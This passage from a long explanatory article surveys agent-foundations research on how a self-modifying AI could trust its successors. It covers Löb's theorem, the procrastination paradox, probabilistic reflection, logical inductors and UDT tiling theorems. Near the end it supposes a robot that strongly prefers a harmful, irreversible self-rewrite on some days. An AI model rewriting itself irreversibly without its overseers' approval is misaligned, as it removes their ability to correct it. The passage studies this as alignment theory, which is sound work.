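The commenter had taken trust to mean willingness to rely on another agent for critical tasks. The author also rejected this definition, arguing that people trust their own reasoning and any definition that rules this out must be wrong. The commenter later conceded that he had been wrong to insist on a definition that makes the obstacle unavoidable, though he still did not understand what the post was proposing.

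The post is right that an agent can act on its theorems without proving that they are true. Gödel machines do this. We could treat delegation the same way and let the robot install, without proof, any successor that follows the same rule it does. Löb's theorem would not prevent this, because the robot would have nothing to prove. But the agent with the button could then wait forever, since leaving its program running is equivalent to installing a successor that follows the same rule. We cannot determine which successors to allow by giving the symbols an interpretation.

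### Is the model too unlike real AI?

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents do not maximise utility, and that AI's recent success came from a shift from logic to statistical learning. Fallenstein and Soares's model partly answers the first objection, since their agent compares expected utilities and faces the same obstacle. However, their agent still does not maximise utility, because it accepts anything provably at least as good as its default.

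The second point is harder to answer. In the comments on the 2013 MIRI post, a critic objected that the model might be only one of 10¹⁰ equally plausible models of AI. He compared it to modelling a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own weights. He thought researchers should wait until they had a clearer idea of what advanced AI would look like, and meanwhile help people who care about global welfare reach positions of influence.

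Yudkowsky replied that a first formal model is useful because it lets people state precisely what it can't do. He said he would also welcome a paper on how one economy could build another while preserving the prices of the things people value for their own sake. He used chess to illustrate why one ought to solve the simple case first. A program that would play perfectly with unlimited computing power is very far from a practical chess program, but someone who couldn't even describe the first would have no hope of building the second. He admitted that nobody can be certain self-modification is similar.

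The critic's 10¹⁰ was an illustration rather than an estimate, and the number of models matters only if each has its own problems. There is some reason to think this problem is more general. The argument about the button involves no axioms or proofs, only an agent that is confident in its successor's conclusions. Fallenstein and Soares add that a system designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs falls into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Ahrenbach goes further, saying that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are unsuitable for reflective agents because they rest on logics such as S5 and KD45, though these logics fail only once self-reference is added.

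Fallenstein and Soares concede that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but argue that it is a natural one for reasoning about source code. They expect self-improving systems to use it when they need very high confidence in some property of a new version. The obstacle does not arise for systems that choose their successors by benchmark scores instead.

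## Probabilities in place of proofs

An agent that cannot prove its successor's conclusions true might still consider them 99% likely, and approve the successor on that basis. This requires a rule for what probability an agent should give to a sentence it has neither proved nor refuted, and standard probability theory does not provide one.

### Uncertainty about theorems

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) distinguish two ways of being uncertain about a computer's output. We may not know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss we didn't see. Or we may know the program and the input but not have worked out the result, for example if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. We reduce the first kind of uncertainty by observing the world, and Bayes' theorem covers it. We reduce the second kind by thinking, and the laws of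 probability don't allow for it.

By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If φ is a theorem of arithmetic, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies φ, so an agent must be at least as confident of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore give every theorem probability 1, however long its shortest proof. Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that an agent need only respect an implication once it has proved it, but this does not settle what probability the agent should give φ before it has found a proof.

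The usual defence of the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can take money from anyone who breaks them, by offering bets that together are certain to lose. By this standard, everyone who is not logically omniscient is irrational, because the bookmaker needs to know only one theorem that the agent doesn't.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Let P(φ) be the probability that an agent gives to φ, and suppose that the agent's language has a symbol for P. Then "P(φ) < ½" is also a sentence, and ideally the agent would give it probability 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false. The diagonal lemma rules that out, because it supplies a liar sentence L equivalent to "P(L) < ½". If P(L) is below ½, the agent gives probability 1 to "P(L) < ½" and therefore to L, which is a contradiction. If P(L) is not below ½, the agent gives both sentences probability 0, which is also a contradiction.

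In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a weaker *reflection principle* for all rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

The agent knows its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but not exactly. This is enough to block the liar:

1. Suppose that P(L) is below ½. Choose b = ½ and any a below P(L). The agent is then certain that P(L) < ½, so it is certain of L, and P(L) is 1 after all.
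2. Suppose that P(L) is above ½. With a = ½, the agent is certain that P(L) > ½, so it is certain that L is false, and P(L) is 0 after all.
3. So P(L) is exactly ½. The principle now requires the agent to be certain that P(L) is between 0.499 and 0.501, and likewise for every other interval around ½. It does not require certainty about which side of ½ P(L) is on, so the agent can give L probability ½ without contradiction.

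The inequalities in the principle's condition must be strict. A comment on *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* quotes the condition as "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b". A tautology has probability 1, so we could then set both a and b to 1, and the agent would have to be certain that this probability is both greater and less than 1.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result as a loophole in Alfred Tarski's theorem. The theorem says that no sufficiently expressive language can define its own truth, but such a language can still contain its own probability function. The liar sentence, which has no truth value in Kripke's theory, gets an ordinary probability here. MIRI argues that little is lost because most meaningful claims are uncertain anyway. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* stays closer to Kripke's theory, and its approach may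 determine only that some sentences have a probability somewhere from 0 to 1.

### Why Löb's theorem does not carry over

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The reflection principle gives a short demonstration. Read □φ as "P(φ) = 1", and take any sentence φ:

- If P(φ) is less than 1, the agent is certain that it is. The agent is therefore certain of "if P(φ) = 1, then φ", because it is certain that the "if" part is false.
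- If P(φ) is 1, the agent is certain of φ, and so of the same conditional.

The agent is thus certain, for every φ, that if it is certain of φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proved "if φ is provable, then φ" for every φ would prove every sentence, including ⊥, but this agent still assigns ⊥ probability 0.

Löb's proof fails for this agent at its tenth line, which goes from ψ to □ψ. When φ is ⊥, Löb's sentence ψ is equivalent to "P(ψ) < 1". If P(ψ) were less than 1, the agent would be certain of that, and so of ψ, which is a contradiction. P(ψ) is therefore 1. Because the agent is certain of ψ, it is also certain that P(ψ) is less than 1, which is false. It thus accepts ψ but rejects □ψ. Its error is tiny, because it is also certain that P(ψ) is above 0.999, above 0.9999 and so on, but it still has a false belief, as did the agents in Herreshoff's waterfall.

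Henkin's sentence has a probabilistic counterpart, a sentence H equivalent to "P(H) > ½". The reflection principle implies that P(H) is 0, ½ or 1, but does not determine which. qmaurmann's *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) started from an attempt to settle such "truth-teller" sentences with a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem.

Armstrong did not use his observation to prove that any agent would approve its successors. Avoiding Löb's theorem is not enough for such a proof, because the procrastination paradox can still arise.

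### A market in sentences

Christiano and his co-authors showed that suitable probabilities exist, but not how to compute them. Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm for computing probabilities that meet a different set of requirements. They treat each sentence φ as a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the agent's probability for φ on that day.

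A *deductive process* publishes a growing list of proved sentences. On day n, for instance, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. *Traders* are programs that decide each day how many shares to buy or sell at the current prices. They must be efficient, meaning that each trader produces its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

We value a trader's shares under every assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent, by propositional logic, with the list so far. A trader *exploits* the market if the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed amount under any of these assignments but can rise without limit. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it.

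Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day and, once the proof was on the list, gain 50 cents a day without limit. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose T proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, every remaining assignment makes at least one of them true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

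The algorithm has to set prices that no efficient trader can exploit, even though the traders can see the prices. It can do this because Garrabrant and colleagues require the amounts a trader buys and sells to vary continuously with the prices. If a trader buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 cents, there is a price in between at which it does neither. Each day the algorithm combines a growing number of traders into a single large one, and finds prices at which the large trader makes no trades. Such prices might not exist if a trader could jump from buying to selling. For example, a trader could buy a sentence equivalent to "my price today is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, so it would trade at every price.

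### What a logical inductor learns

Suppose a slow program controls the robot's arm, and φₙ means "in test position n, the program keeps the arm below its limit". For each n, running the program proves φₙ but takes far longer than n days, and no general proof covers every position. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(φₙ) still converges to 1. The result holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down efficiently, however long their proofs are.

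To see why, suppose the price of φₙ on day n were below 99 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for the proof, and then repeat this with a later sentence. It would gain at least a cent each time and never risk more than a dollar, so it would exploit the market. The same argument works for every other price below a dollar.

Often the truth follows no pattern that an efficient program can find. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles at about 10 cents until the digit is known. If the frequency of true sentences among those priced at about 80 cents settles down, it settles at about 80%. But it may not settle down. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where one unpredictable digit of π decides the truth of a whole block. A price of 50 cents is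 reasonable for each sentence, but after a long block of true sentences, nearly everything the agent priced at 50 cents has been true.

A logical inductor also comes to trust the theory behind its deductive process, if that theory is consistent. For any computable function f, the probability on day n that the theory has no proof of a contradiction within f(n) symbols converges to 1. The agent needs no proof of this, whereas Duclaux and colleagues had to ask how long such proofs must be. But the probability of the general statement "Peano arithmetic is consistent" converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1, because Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes it. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that a program could match the first result by assuming every theory is consistent until somebody finds a contradiction. But a logical inductor also learns to distrust an efficiently listed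 series of inconsistent theories before their contradictions are found.

A logical inductor is accurate about its own current prices, up to a margin that shrinks over time. If today's price for φₙ is between a and b, and not too close to either, the agent becomes nearly certain that it is between them. If the price is clearly outside that range, the agent becomes nearly certain that it is outside. The margin deals with liar sentences much as it did in the reflection principle. For example, suppose χₙ is equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents". The price of χₙ on day n converges to 80 cents as n grows, and gets so close that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side it will be on.

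It also learns to trust its later beliefs more than its current ones. If its current prices were predictably lower than its later prices, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, describes this as "strong trust in their own reasoning process". This trust is strong compared with what a theory can prove about itself, but it applies only to the later prices of the same algorithm, so extending it to a rewritten agent would need a further argument.

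### Adding an axiom to the list

Before an agent adopts a new axiom ψ, it can estimate what it would believe afterwards by conditioning on ψ. On day n, the conditional probability of φ given ψ is Pₙ(φ ∧ ψ) divided by Pₙ(ψ), with a maximum of 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these conditional probabilities form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added. This also holds if the agent conditions on a list of axioms that grows by one each day.

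This requires that the agent has not ruled ψ out. If ψ is consistent with the theory, its price cannot converge to 0. Otherwise a trader with one dollar could buy a share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than its dollar but would collect unlimited shares that might each be worth $1.

A false axiom that is consistent with the others becomes as certain as a true one. If the list includes the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the agent becomes certain that a contradiction exists but expects that no search of any computable length will find it.

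An axiom that contradicts the others does more damage. Once the contradiction appears in the list, no assignment of truth values is consistent with the list, so traders' shares can't be valued. No trader then counts as exploiting the market, and any prices satisfy the criterion. The agent does not come to believe everything, as a deductively closed agent would, but nothing constrains what it believes.

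The list can only grow, so it has no direct counterpart to deleting an axiom. A modeller could instead start with a logical inductor for an empty theory and condition it on the axioms the agent currently accepts. If the agent deleted an axiom, the modeller would stop conditioning on it.

### No guarantee for any particular day

A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we set all its prices to 0 on day 23, or on each of the first million days, because changing finitely many days never affects whether a trader can profit without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues' results all concern the long run. For any margin of error, the prices for a given pattern eventually stay within it, but the criterion puts no limit on how long this takes.

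This is a serious gap for an agent that has to decide today whether to install a successor. On day 17, for example, the agent may not yet have learned how "and" works, and might price φ ∧ ψ at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent. Without the maximum, that would give a conditional probability of 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It converges slowly, uses its resources inefficiently, and does not choose which questions to work on.

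### When self-modification has no advantage

Demski and colleagues ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would have no reason to change itself. They model a *policy* as a table that gives an action for each observation. Some of these actions are self-modifying and overwrite entries in the table. Each self-modifying action has a twin that looks the same from outside but leaves the table unchanged. To get a policy's *effective policy*, we replace every self-modifying action with its twin and write the changes it would have made directly into the table.

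Suppose the robot can rewire itself today so that it will leave the striped block alone tomorrow. Under the effective policy, it only pretends to rewire itself but still leaves the block alone tomorrow.

The agents follow *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action that it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. In the standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An ordinary agent that sees heads refuses, because paying can only lose it money. But before the toss, an agent that would pay on heads expects to gain ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, so an ordinary agent would choose to rewire itself to pay, while a UDT agent pays without any rewiring.

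The simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1, a version that chooses the whole policy with the highest expected utility. It requires *policy fairness*: if two policies have the same effective policy, they have the same expected utility. A fair environment may punish the robot for walking east, since it could walk elsewhere, but not for being written in C++. Under this assumption, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy:

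1. Let π be any policy that includes self-modification, and let π′ be its effective policy.
2. π′ includes no self-modification, so it is its own effective policy. π and π′ therefore have the same effective policy.
3. By policy fairness, π and π′ have the same expected utility.
4. Every self-modifying policy is thus matched by an equally good policy without self-modification, so the agent has no strict preference for any of them.

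The agent may still be indifferent between rewriting itself and staying as it is, and the theorem does not prevent a rewrite in that case. The model also lets the agent choose any table without using time or other resources, so it leaves out a Gödel machine's main reason for rewriting itself, which is to get better results from limited time. Demski and colleagues object that one calculation fixes every action in advance. The agent therefore never has to do what the Vingean principle requires, which is to trust a later decision that it cannot predict.

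They therefore turn to UDT 1.0, which chooses each action separately and may be uncertain about its other choices. An agent using UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red. It would then have a reason to modify itself to use UDT 1.1.

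To exclude such cases, the second theorem also assumes *policy coordination*. If a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, then each of its actions, considered separately, must also look at least as good as the action the agent actually takes. Suppose the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action after some observation. Fairness implies that its effective policy is as good as its actual one, so by coordination the effective policy's action after that observation looks at least as good as the self-modifying one. But the effective policy's action is not self-modifying, which contradicts the strict preference.

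Demski and colleagues object that too much here depends on the coordination assumption. They say the agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

Their third theorem replaces this assumption with several narrower ones. Each self-modification may change only one other entry in the table, and may not force a further self-modification. Fairness now means that rewiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire and then taking the forced action. The agent also knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 later, and expects its later choice to fit with its best choice now. The robot can then reason as follows:

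1. Rewiring myself to leave the block alone tomorrow is worth the same as pretending to, and then leaving it alone.
2. That pair of actions is worth no more than the best pair available.
3. If tomorrow I take my part of the best pair, whatever it is, I can expect at least the value of that pair.
4. I will do that anyway, so rewiring gains me nothing.

Step 3 is an assumption that Demski and colleagues call *faith in joint argmax*. The robot need not know which action it will choose tomorrow, but it must not underestimate how good that action will be. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move, and admit that the assumption nearly violates the Vingean principle. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, so a full version would need something like the 2013 reflection scheme, which they consider computationally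 infeasible.

### Updateless agents that learn by thinking

Logical inductors look like a natural replacement for the idealised probabilities in these theorems, since they can estimate the results of calculations they have not finished. But Demski and colleagues have not yet been able to prove a tiling theorem for them. Martín Soto and Demski earlier developed a version of UDT for such agents, but they do not consider it a good one, and it did not lead to a tiling theorem either.

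One difficulty is that UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and those of a logical inductor can be almost anything. The agent should therefore defer to what it has learned by thinking, but only when this is an advantage. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the coin example in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Nobody has found conditions that make a logical inductor defer to the results of its own thinking only when this is an advantage.

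It is also unclear what such an agent observes when it thinks. Its knowledge includes all the probabilities it currently assigns to sentences, so Demski and colleagues propose treating the full list of these probabilities as the observation. But a sentence that states the whole list is longer than any sentence on it, so the agent has no meaningful probability for that sentence.

Sam Eisenstat's unpublished *Bayesian logical induction* assigns prices to these very long sentences. It requires today's price for φ to equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by the probability of each possible price list. If there is a ¼ chance that tomorrow's price will be 90 cents and a ¾ chance that it will be 50 cents, today's price must be 60 cents. Each day's change in price then counts as an ordinary Bayesian update. However, an agent could also meet this requirement by being certain that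 no price will ever change, and it would then have given probability 0 to any change that did occur. Demski and colleagues conclude that the proposal is incomplete. They conjecture that a few more conditions would suffice, for example requiring an agent that believes a general statement to believe its instances too, even the very long ones.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed note, claims to remove the need for omniscience from the third theorem. Its starting point appears sound. If faith in joint argmax fails by at most ε, then the advantage of self-modification is also at most ε, because the proof uses that assumption only once and the other steps do not magnify the error. The note then argues that if an agent learns the value of pairs of actions by trying them, its average error tends to 0. In the version with the fewest assumptions about those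 values, the agent must keep trying every pair forever, though less and less often. It can test the harmless twin of each self-modification, so it never has to carry out an irreversible one.

Even if the proofs are correct, they rest on several assumptions. The note still limits each self-modification to one changed entry, and it relies on the extra conditions that Demski and colleagues only conjectured would help. It also acknowledges that a successor with its own logical inductor would require a different argument. Finally, the robot's average preference for a harmful rewrite could tend to 0 even if it strongly preferred the rewrite on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. A single irreversible rewrite on day 10 would replace the agent that the theorem describes.
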